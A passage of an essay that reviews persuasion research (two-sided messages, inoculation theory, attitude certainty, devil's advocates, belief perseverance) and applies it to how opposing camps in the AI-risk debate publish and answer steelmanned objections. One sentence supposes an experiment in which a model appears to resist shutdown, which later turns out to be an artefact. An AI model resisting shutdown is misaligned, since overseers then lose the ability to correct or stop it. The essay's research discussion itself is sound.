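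Lumsdaine and Irving Janis later looked at how long such persuasion lasts. In their experiment, published in 1953, people heard a one-sided or a two-sided talk arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. The two talks were about equally persuasive at first. Some listeners then heard a talk arguing the opposite. Among them, the effect of the one-sided talk nearly disappeared, while most of the effect of the two-sided talk remained.

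### Why a reply matters more than a mention

Later researchers repeated this kind of comparison many times, and on average two-sided messages were about as persuasive as one-sided ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 107 results from about 20,000 people and found a correlation of −0.002 between two-sidedness and persuasion. That was the closest to zero of the 30 message design choices they compared, including humour and the amount of evidence. Individual results varied widely, and O'Keefe and Hoeken estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27.

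The average combines two opposite effects. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* gives the results of O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of the same 107 comparisons. In the 42 where the message answered the opposing arguments, it persuaded people slightly better than a one-sided message, with a correlation of 0.08. In the 65 where the message only mentioned them, it did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.05. Mike Allen had found the same pattern in a smaller meta-analysis in 1991. If half of all readers are persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54% of those who read the replies are persuaded, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided message.

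O'Keefe's explanation is that mentioning an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree, while answering it gives them a reason to set the objection aside. Unanswered objections may have had the first effect in a poll where a list of counterarguments lowered people's estimates of AI risk. Outside advertising, audiences also found speakers who replied to objections more credible than speakers who ignored them.

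This creates a bad incentive for anyone who publishes a steelman. Suppose the twelve researchers collect five serious objections and can properly answer four. The honest course is to print the fifth and admit that they have no answer, but an unanswered objection tends to reduce support, and a feeble reply might reduce it less. O'Keefe's averages measure how persuasive the replies were, not whether they were correct. He also describes a result that people who read closely, for instance because a topic affects them, respond more to the quality of the arguments. This offers some protection, since a feeble reply should then work best on members who skim.

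### How inoculation works

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis asked how to make a belief resistant to future attacks. They thought exposing people to weakened counterarguments might help them resist stronger ones, much as vaccination with a weakened virus helps the body build defences against the full-strength one. The treatment makes people aware that others may attack their belief and shows them some of the counterarguments together with refutations.

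McGuire and Papageorgis studied *cultural truisms*, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. Students read refuted counterarguments to some truisms, read only supporting arguments for others, and read nothing about the rest. A few days later they read strong attacks on the truisms. Their belief fell least in the truisms for which they had read refuted counterarguments.

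Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Sixty Years Later* with 679 Dutch students and two truisms: that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is important. Each student received the same treatment for both truisms. The attack came two to seven days later, and students rated their belief from 1 to 15 just after the treatment and again after the attack.

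| Treatment | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refuted counterarguments | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Students given supporting arguments had the highest belief at first, but the arguments gave them no protection. Inoculated students began with the lowest belief and ended with the highest. The result was less consistent when Fransen and colleagues analyzed the topics separately. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points among inoculated students and 3.04 among untreated students. On antibiotics, it fell by 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

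The standard summary of later research is a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains. Converted to *d*, the difference in standard deviations, its results show an advantage for inoculation of about 0.43 over no treatment and about 0.22 over supporting arguments. The typical inoculated person therefore resisted an attack better than about two thirds of untreated people and 59% of those who had read supporting arguments. Only about half of the studies included the comparison with supporting arguments. Banas and Rains also had to leave out all of McGuire's experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

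If the resistance has no good reason behind it, it is a kind of entrenchment. A survey taken just after a community publishes its steelman would miss this entrenchment, and might even show a small dip in confidence.

The treatment also looks a lot like Begby's evidential preemption. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, describes an experiment whose refutational messages began by telling students that the belief was obviously true, that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it, and that it would be wise to know the fallacies in them. A member of either camp in the AI debate could write a similar introduction to a newcomers' guide without thinking of it as a psychological treatment.

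### Objections that nobody answered

It is sensible to resist an argument after seeing a good refutation of it, but harder to justify resisting a different argument that nobody has refuted. In a follow-up, also in 1961, Papageorgis and McGuire refuted some counterarguments to a belief and then attacked it with others. The refutations still gave the belief substantial protection.

McGuire did not get this result in a further experiment on 168 students, which used four health truisms. Average belief was 12.44 on the 15-point scale among students who saw neither a defence nor an attack, and 9.94 among those who saw only an attack. When the attack used the refuted arguments, refutations protected belief almost completely, keeping it at about 12.2. When the attack used new arguments, belief fell to about 9.8, about the same as with no defence. But students who read supporting arguments as well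 as refutations stayed at about 11.5 even against new arguments.

McGuire thought timing explained the difference. In his experiment the defence and the attack came in the same session, but the two earlier studies that found broader protection had separated them by two days or a week. He suggested that refutations prompt people to look for support by showing them that their belief is vulnerable. Students who had never defended a truism would need time to find that support, and supplying it directly would make the wait unnecessary. He had not tested this explanation by varying the delay. Later studies have also found protection against arguments the treatment did not mention.

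On McGuire's account, someone who reads "The Best Case Against Us" on Monday may find it easier to resist an unrelated objection on Friday. Their added resistance is reasonable if they spent the week finding new evidence. If they only went over the familiar reasons for their view, they are counting the same evidence twice, as Yudkowsky described. They also have no answer to the new objection, though they may feel that they do.

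### Contested beliefs and false ones

Research communities rarely hold truisms. Nearly everyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has heard the idea called science fiction, and nearly every prominent sceptic has been called complacent. McGuire warned against applying his findings to beliefs that people know are controversial. He expected supporting arguments to work better for such beliefs, because people would already see the need for them. He also thought people might avoid refutations because these would remind them how strong the opposing arguments are.

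Many later experiments have used contested topics anyway, and truisms have become harder to find. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original truisms on 56 students, none reached the required average of 13, although they kept the statement about antibiotics so they could reuse his materials. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) came closer to the situation of a research group by having participants defend a disputed belief themselves in a discussion. The results favoured the idea that doing so inoculates people. The study was a small extension of the theory, and it would be worth repeating with experts who have argued about a question for years.

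A belief that is contested in public can also be close to a truism for a particular person. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey did not know what "instrumental convergence" meant, so some of those who think AI is a controllable tool may never have encountered the main argument against that view. A student who joins an AI safety reading group and talks mostly to its members can be just as sheltered from the arguments that things will go well. Such people resemble McGuire's students more than the leading figures of either camp do.

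The most important question for a research community is whether inoculation can protect a false belief against a true argument. McGuire did not set out to test this, since he chose beliefs that his students accepted as obviously correct. But his procedure did not depend on the beliefs being correct. The refutations worked even though, as he told the students afterwards, he had prepared the messages strictly as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence or expert opinion.

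One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should get a chest X-ray each year to catch tuberculosis early. Health authorities stopped recommending this long ago. McGuire reported averages across the four beliefs, so his results don't show how well the refutations protected that one, and the information in his attacks was only "purportedly" factual. The wartime broadcasts are better evidence that a two-sided message can promote a false belief, but the soldiers did not then face a true counterargument. A direct test would inoculate people against objections to a claim the experimenters know to be false, later present a sound argument against the claim, and compare these people with others who had read nothing. Until someone does this with beliefs like those in the AI debate, it is reasonable to assume that inoculation protects any belief people apply it to.

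### Better judgement or more suspicion

In most current work on inoculation, researchers use online games and short videos to teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, such as playing on emotions, and then ask them to judge news items. Fransen and colleagues point out that the original treatment instead strengthened one belief against attacks on it. The newer kind is meant to improve people's judgement in general, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

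Early studies mostly reported that people identified more misinformation after the training. As Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains, there are two ways to do this. People can get better at telling true items from false ones, or they can call more of everything false. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of research on wartime radar operators, separates the two. It uses the *hit rate* (*H*), which here is the share of false items that people call false, and the *false alarm rate* (*F*), the share of true items that they call false. A common version of the calculation is:

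discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling true from false, and a lower *c* means they are more willing to call things false. An invented example shows why both rates matter.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
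|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After training that breeds suspicion | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After training that improves judgement | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 |

A researcher who looked only at hits would prefer the training that breeds suspicion, although it taught people nothing about which items were false.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed existing studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games made players warier of news in general but no better at telling true from false. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported a similar rise in general scepticism from new data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both games and videos helped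 participants tell true from false, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall.

The larger analysis deserves more weight than the first, which covered eight studies, and Stafford says it moved him back towards thinking the training works. He hesitates because Simchon and colleagues used only experiments from their own extended research group. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false news items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it. Hoes and colleagues' data are independent, so they deserve more weight than one study in 34 would suggest. For now the evidence favours some real improvement on the kind of material this group uses, and is much less clear about other material.

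Arguments between researchers are very different from health misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of misinformation mainly on whether a claim shows evidence of manipulation. It counts as misinformation a technically accurate headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, because the headline implied without evidence that the vaccine was to blame. This may be a sensible way to judge headlines, but a mistaken argument about AI can be sober and carefully sourced, and a correct warning of catastrophe would probably frighten people. Someone trained to distrust emotional language might dismiss the correct warning and accept the mistaken argument.

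The same two measures apply to a community that answers its critics in advance, with objections in place of news items. A hit is an unsound objection that members reject, and a false alarm is a sound one that they reject. Suppose "The Best Case Against Us" raises the share of unsound objections that members reject from 60% to 70%. It could also raise the share of sound objections they reject, say from 30% to 40%. To measure both, a study should give members a mixture of sound and unsound objections without saying which is which. The hard part is agreeing on which objections are sound, so it would be best to start with technical ones that a later proof or experiment has settled.

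### Debunking easy targets

In *The Cowpox of Doubt* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander applies the idea of inoculation to people who pride themselves on clear thinking. Cowpox is the mild infection that doctors once used to protect people against smallpox. Alexander criticizes enthusiasts who keep debunking homeopathy, creationism and the claim that the moon landings were a hoax, although neither they nor their friends were ever tempted to believe these things. He agrees that the beliefs are wrong, but worries that the habit teaches people that all false beliefs are obvious and that anyone who urges them to consider the other side is a shill, so that "we are vaccinating people against doubt".

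He also thinks it rewards carelessness. People say that no study has ever found homeopathy to work, when dozens have, including large double-blind trials. Someone can make this mistake about homeopathy and still reach the right conclusion, but may later use the same shortcut on a question where the other side has good studies. A commenter, Ken Arromdee, replied that people who say "no evidence" normally mean "no good evidence".

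The essay makes two claims, one better supported than the other. The first is that weak arguments against a belief protect it from stronger arguments on the same subject. Alexander gives the example of a Christian who hears that Jesus was copied from the god Mithras, looks it up, finds that it is untrue, and becomes more sceptical of the next atheist argument. Papageorgis and McGuire found something similar, although the effect was modest and they studied truisms rather than a contested religion.

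The other claim is that debunking homeopathy makes people less able to doubt their own side about something unrelated, such as politics. McGuire's experiments give little support to this. Students' belief in a truism fell by 2.5 points when it was attacked without having been defended, even though they had read defences of other health beliefs in the same session. Any protection that spread from those beliefs was therefore too weak to stop the fall. However, McGuire did not compare these students with others who had read no defences, and habits built up over years may spread further than the effects of a single reading.

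The research on games is also relevant because the games teach general lessons that people then apply to new items. If Modirrousta-Galian and Higham are right, such lessons can make people more suspicious of claims in general. In a community, this would leave members with less doubt about their own view, as Alexander worries, because they meet most objections as claims from outside. Simchon and colleagues' results count against even this version of the worry, at least for news.

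The better-supported claim is the one relevant to the AI debate, because the weak arguments there are on the same subject as the strong ones. Some people who worry about AI spend a lot of time answering the suggestion that one could always pull the plug, and some sceptics spend a lot of time mocking the idea that robots will come to hate us. Both are weak versions of arguments that serious opponents make about human control and about the goals of AI systems. Someone who has watched their own side defeat the weak version many times may be harder to persuade when they meet the strong one.

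## Experiments on resisting arguments and on devil's advocates

McGuire measured how far an attack lowered people's belief, so by his measure an attack failed if it left belief unchanged. The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty suspected that such an attack might still change how sure people felt. They tested this in a series of experiments in 2002. *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004) describes those experiments and some later work.

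### Surviving an attack that looks strong

University students read a proposal to require comprehensive exams for graduation, which students tend to dislike. The experimenters said they were gathering reactions for the university and asked the students to list counterarguments. These students all read the same four arguments, including that grades would improve and that graduates would earn higher starting salaries. The experimenters told some students beforehand that these were the university's strongest arguments, and told others that they were weak ones, included because the researchers wanted reactions to every kind of argument. A control group learned about the possible exams but then read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments.

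| | No message | Message called weak | Message called strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, first experiment | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| Certainty, first experiment | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Attitude, second experiment | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Certainty, second experiment | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |
| Correlation of attitude with voting intention, second experiment | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Attitudes were much the same in every group, so the message had no effect by the usual standard. But students who thought they had resisted a strong message were more certain of their view than the control group, by a little over half a standard deviation in the first experiment and about 0.4 in the second. Their attitudes also better predicted how they intended to vote on the exams. Students who thought the message was weak gained no certainty. The two groups' counterarguments were similar in number, quality and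 focus, so better counterarguments do not explain the extra certainty.

People also have to notice that they have resisted a message before they become more certain. When Tormala and Petty led some students to believe that the message had persuaded them, those students became no more certain. In another experiment, students spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated task and then read a second message with new arguments for the exams. Those who had resisted a first message introduced as strong hardly changed their views, while those who had resisted one introduced as weak changed theirs as much as the control group did. This is a small example of people becoming less responsive to later evidence, and a few words of introduction were enough to produce it.

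In two further papers in 2004, Tormala and Petty found that students who argued against a message became more certain only if it came from a source with high expertise. The students also had to be thinking carefully, either because the situation encouraged it or because they generally enjoyed thinking. The effect appeared even when nobody told them to look for counterarguments. A research community meets these conditions more fully than most audiences, since its members read critics with relevant expertise and habitually look for faults.

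Another laboratory has since tested the effect of the labels. Blankenship and colleagues gave 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients a message against the tests. They gave 287 other students a message in favour of a programme of work for their university, which students could leave only by paying out-of-state tuition. A note with each message described its arguments as either the strongest or the weakest available. The students wrote down their thoughts, which a computer appeared to analyse. Every student received a score of 9 out of 10, with feedback that they had either refuted the message very well or given strong support to their own opinion.

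Students who believed they had refuted the message were more certain when it was labelled "strong" than when it was labelled "weak", by 7.0 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale for drug tests and 6.9 to 6.4 for university work. (The paper gives both differences as 0.53 standard deviations, but its figures for university work give about 0.34.) The label made no difference among students who believed they had only supported their own side. Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so the results can't show whether the "strong" label raised certainty or the "weak" one lowered it. The "weak" label may have lowered it, since students who read the "weak" message in Tormala and Petty's first experiment were less certain than the control group, though that difference could be due to chance.

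### When the label is accurate

Calling an argument a steelman tells readers that it is strong, so on this evidence, refuting it should make them more certain of their own views than refuting the same argument under a plainer name. "The Best Case Against Us" labels its arguments as the strongest available and replies to them point by point, which is the kind of resistance for which labels matter.

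It can be reasonable to respond to such a label. Students who heard that they were reading the university's strongest arguments were in effect told that it had no better ones. Someone who can answer the other side's best case has reason to feel surer, and even to expect little from the next message, whereas answering a deliberately weak case doesn't show how they would do against a good one. So the students drew a fairly sensible conclusion from false information. People also respond to real quality. According to Blankenship and colleagues, one of the 2002 experiments used arguments that actually were compelling or specious, and students became more certain after refuting the compelling ones.

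The difference is who chose the arguments. Students had good reason to assume that the university had picked its own best points. The twelve researchers picked their opponents' points, so the added certainty is warranted only if those points had a real chance of exposing a flaw. The simplest evidence would be for opponents to agree that the essay contains their best case. If readers have only the essay's title as evidence, that is where their extra certainty comes from.

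Given the finding about expertise, an essay that rebuts Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun by name will probably leave readers more certain than one that rebuts an anonymous commenter. This is reasonable up to a point, because experts usually have better arguments. But a famous researcher's remark in an interview may be much weaker than the anonymous comment, and readers who judge by the name will then become more certain from seeing the weaker argument rebutted.

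### Doubting one's own replies

Certainty can also fall without the attitude changing. In an experiment that Tormala and Petty reported in 2003, students rated their attitude to the exams and their certainty about it, read the proposal and listed counterarguments. A computer then told each student, at random, that their counterarguments were strong or weak, supposedly in comparison with other students'. Attitudes didn't change in either group. Students told that their counterarguments were weak became less certain, while the others stayed at about 7 on a nine-point scale. Students could also volunteer to telephone others about the benefits of the exams. Attitudes predicted how many calls students offered to make among those told that their counterarguments were strong (a correlation of 0.42), but not reliably among the rest (0.16).

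The students couldn't judge their own replies well enough to ignore a made-up score. "The Best Case Against Us" gets its scores mostly from colleagues who already agree with the twelve who wrote it. If a respected critic said the rebuttals were poor, the twelve might keep their estimate of 70% but hold it with much less conviction.

How people resist a message can also affect how certain they are afterwards. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes a 2007 experiment in which students resisted a message that only a minority supported. Some then learned that they had rejected it because of who was behind it, and that this was not a legitimate reason. These students ended up the least certain of their views. The same effect should make people less certain when they dismiss critics because of their employer or funding. But it depends on their feeling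 that the dismissal was unfair, and a community that teaches newcomers to distrust the other camp has removed that feeling.

### Trying to refute an argument and failing

In 2004 Derek Rucker and Petty studied people who try to refute a message and end up persuaded by it. They used messages so compelling that even people who set out to find fault had trouble doing so. These people changed their attitudes about as much as people who had simply thought the message over, but they were more certain of their new attitudes. They could tell themselves that they had looked for drawbacks and found none.

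The same thing could easily happen to newcomers in the AI debate. A student who tries and fails to refute the case for catastrophe may join the worried camp with more conviction than one who read the same arguments neutrally, and a student who fails to refute the case for controllable AI may become an equally firm sceptic. A beginner has little chance of finding, in a week's reading, a flaw that specialists have missed, so the failure is mostly evidence about the beginner's skill. The experiments show only that people become more confident after such failures, not whether they take their own lack of knowledge into account.

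### Claiming to have considered both sides

The studies of two-sided messages in the previous section compared texts with different content. Rucker, Petty and Pablo Briñol (2008) kept the content the same and varied only the impression that somebody had weighed both sides. Kellogg Insight's *What’s in a Message Frame?* (2009) explains that the idea came from shopping websites. Some sites sort each customer's comments under "pros" and "cons", and others print them as a single block.

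In five experiments, people read about products such as a cordless telephone, a toothpaste or a pain reliever. They liked the product about equally however the researchers framed the information, but they were more certain of their opinion when the description made clear that its source had considered the negatives as well as the positives. In one study they were also more willing to buy the product. For a mountain bike, *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* attributes the difference in certainty to how complete people thought the information was. When a source had looked for drawbacks and reported few, readers assumed that few existed.

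This goes further than O'Keefe's finding that answering an objection makes a message more persuasive, because readers need not see any objection or answer. Just stating in an introduction that the authors have considered the strongest counterarguments could be enough to raise readers' certainty. If the statement is true, it is useful testimony, but readers can't check it the way they could check a reply.

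The same review describes a possible remedy. In a 1992 study, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr asked some people to think about particular features of a bicycle, then gave everyone a description that left one of those features out. People who had thought about the missing feature were less certain about their opinion of the bicycle. The soldiers in 1945 who noticed that the broadcast had left out Russia reacted in much the same way. A community could therefore list the objections it doesn't answer next to the ones it does. This would make readers' certainty better match what the essay covers, but would probably make the essay less persuasive.

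### An opponent who is only playing a part

Readers generally know when the author of a steelman rejects it. Such an author is acting as a devil's advocate. The term comes from an office the Catholic Church created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In two studies published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with *authentic dissent*, disagreement from people who hold the opposing view. Nemeth describes both studies in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

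In the first study, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, which rose in steps of $75,000. Everyone privately favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant received were in fact pre-programmed.

1. The participant learned that two of the others agreed with them.
2. The remaining person either agreed as well or argued for high compensation.
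3. Where this person disagreed, the participant heard either that this was a sincere opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical.
4. After the discussion, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and which side each supported.

People who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, and those thoughts covered both sides. People who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial position. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate has the opposite of its intended effect, and that people seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right. Because the comparison is with sincere dissent, it shows that role-play is a poor substitute for a real opponent, but is weaker evidence that role-play is worse than no opposition.

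Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if people knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted dissent in every condition. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Afterwards participants listed as many solutions as they could. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones. Groups with the three kinds of devil's advocate did equally poorly, even when the advocate was known to believe the position and differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked by the experimenter to argue it.

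Nemeth suggests that people don't try to change the mind of someone playing a role, so they don't have to engage with that person, and that playing a role takes none of the courage of real disagreement. The studies did not test these explanations. As in Tormala and Petty's studies, the words stayed the same, since even the "authentic" dissenter read from a script, and people reacted to what they had been told about those words.

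A published steelman carries both kinds of label, since it is presented as a strong argument that its author doesn't believe. If both lines of research carry over, readers who see it answered should become surer and think mainly of reasons for their own side. None of these experiments combined the two labels, so this is a prediction. It also concerns only readers, and writing a steelman may have different effects. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then face questions about it. Nemeth calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", which is surprising because two experiments failed to reproduce the effects of authentic dissent. The days of work may explain the difference, but one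 admired firm is only an anecdote, and the idea needs its own experiment.

### Evidence in favour of devil's advocates

Older research was more favorable to devil's advocates. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the evidence mixed, citing a 1996 paper by Katzenstein, and says there are some signs that devil's advocates improve a group's performance. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, had 25 groups draw up plans for a complex and poorly defined problem. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic must also offer a rival proposal. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish. Every group had some formal dissent, so the study doesn't show that either technique works better than ordinary discussion.

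These results don't really contradict Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate could be better than nothing and still worse than a sincere opponent. The researchers also measured different things. A critic can improve a plan by exposing a bad assumption, even as everyone in the room becomes more attached to the plan's main idea. Similarly, a research group's internal critics could improve its papers without changing its conclusions.

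Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested how real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate affect *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Participants first said privately how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One plausible reading is that the formal role makes it easier for people who already disagree to say so. If that is right, appointing a critic would do little for a community whose members all agree, but might help one with a quiet minority a good deal.

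### From students to specialists

Most of these participants were students, who read about an exam policy or a toothpaste once and answered questions a few minutes later. The longest gap before a second message was about 15 minutes. *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, which applies Tormala and Petty's account to political attitudes, describes itself as the first investigation of what such processes mean for real-world attitudes and behaviour. Nemeth's groups were small and short-lived, and nobody in them had a career or a friendship at stake.

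The long-run effect of a rise in certainty is also unclear. People who are more certain of their views usually resist persuasion better, but Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, note that the evidence on whether certainty keeps opinions stable over time is mixed. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than always strengthening the attitude. On that account, researchers who feel torn about AI risk could become surer that they are torn without becoming harder to persuade.

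Some differences between students and specialists should weaken the effects. People who already know a lot about a product respond less to two-sided framing because they are confident to begin with, according to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*. Specialists can also judge an argument for themselves, so they rely less on how it is labeled. But few people are specialists in every part of the AI debate. An engineer who trains language models may have to take someone's word that a philosophical argument about machine goals is strong, and a philosopher may have to do the same for an argument that depends on how training works.

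Other differences could strengthen the effects. Specialists think harder about arguments, which was one of the conditions for gaining certainty. They also spend much of their time with people who agree with them, and *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that students became surer of an opinion when they heard that most of their fellow students shared it. The review adds that people grow more confident as they collect information, even when it doesn't make them more accurate, and specialists collect a lot of information over the years. However, people who think of several possible answers are less confident than those who think of one. Years of work on a question could therefore make specialists more or less certain, depending on whether they spend that time gathering support or looking for alternatives.

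The effect of labels would be easy to test on working researchers. Half of a group's members, chosen at random, could receive an objection and its reply under the heading "The strongest objection we know of". The rest would get the same text under the heading "An objection". Everyone would report their credence and certainty before and after reading it, and a month later they would all read a new objection from a real opponent. If the members who saw the stronger heading were more certain and changed their views less after reading the new objection, the heading would have to be the cause.

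## Experiments on belief persistence and backfire

It is usually hard to judge whether someone has responded properly to an argument, because nobody knows exactly how far it should have moved them. It is easier to judge when people learn that all the evidence behind a belief was fake, because the belief should then return to where it stood before they saw that evidence. When it doesn't, psychologists call this *belief perseverance*.

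### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated belief persistence with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenters told them at random that they had done well or badly. The experimenters later explained that the feedback was random, and the students understood and accepted this. Even so, those told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions of the students.

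Debriefing worked better when the experimenters also explained how a first impression can survive the loss of its evidence. Ross and colleagues found that this was generally enough to remove the students' false beliefs about themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that in most early studies of debriefing, the ordinary kind did not completely undo an experiment's effects. In more recent experiments by Miketta, people who had received false negative feedback felt worse and saw others as more hostile, and debriefing did not reverse these effects.

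A journal's retraction notice resembles the ordinary debriefing. Readers learn that a result was wrong, but not which of their other beliefs they formed because of it.

### Theories built on early results

People in the suicide-note experiments formed beliefs about themselves, which they may have had personal reasons to keep. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) asked whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, a question hardly anyone cares about. Students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of his taste for risk. The successful man was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the rest.

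In the second experiment, some of the 60 students wrote an explanation of the pattern they had found. The experimenters then revealed that they had made up both cases and assigned the pattern at random. Finally, the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to new questions. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

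| | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious man succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Learning that the cases were invented removed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth of it among those who had. Each group had just ten students, and the effect of explaining was too small to be sure of on one of the other two measures. Still, two invented cases are very weak evidence for a theory, and some belief in the theory persisted after students learned the truth.

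The students had not misunderstood, and several even worried that the experiment would fail because the opposite pattern seemed so implausible to them. One who had seen the risk-taker succeed warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", though other students had come to believe in a negative relationship just as easily.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some perseverance is reasonable, since a made-up case can draw someone's attention to a real cause. Courage and caution both do help firefighters. But the students had thought of only one of these, and which one depended on random assignment.

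This finding should worry researchers, because explaining results is part of their job. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who works out why early humans might have lived in some region, and who still thinks it likely that they did after the fossils that prompted the idea turn out to be worthless. The same could happen on either side of the AI debate. A safety researcher might see an early experiment in which a model appears to resist shutdown, develop a theory of why such systems protect themselves, and then learn that a badly worded instruction caused the result. A sceptic might explain an early model's failure at some kind of reasoning as a limit of the whole approach, and then learn that the test was faulty. In both cases the explanation would still sound convincing, because the researcher designed it to fit the original result.

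By Bayes' rule, a researcher with 50% credence in a theory should move to 80% after a result that is four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the result is later discredited, their credence should return to 50%. Their explanation for the result counts as evidence only if it has since predicted other findings that hold up, because they would have found an explanation for the opposite result too. A researcher who recorded how far each result moved them would know how much to lower their credence. Without such a record, they soon come to see the 80% as a judgement about the theory and lose track of the experiment it came from.

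### The capital punishment study

Evidence is seldom completely discredited, and people more often face a mix of findings for and against their view. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which Kelly and many others have tried to interpret, tested how people respond to such a mix. Its participants were 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result.

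The students first saw a study's result, then read about its methods, along with criticisms and the researchers' replies. At both stages they reported how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

As the experimenters expected, both sides judged the studies by their conclusions. Supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. This is *biased assimilation*, the tendency to rate evidence more highly when it agrees with one's existing views. The changes students reported are more surprising. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint them in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Positive numbers mean a shift in favour of capital punishment.

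| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Result only: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| With methods, criticisms and replies: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| With methods, criticisms and replies: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies in full | 1.5 | −1.7 |

When students knew only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported shifting their views toward it. The two sides split after reading criticisms of the study and replies to them. Supporters then said that even the study against deterrence had made them more favourable to the death penalty. This is worrying for a research community that publishes critiques with replies, because each side found something to reject and something to keep in that format. But the experiment had two flaws that make the split look larger than it was.

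### Asking people how they have changed

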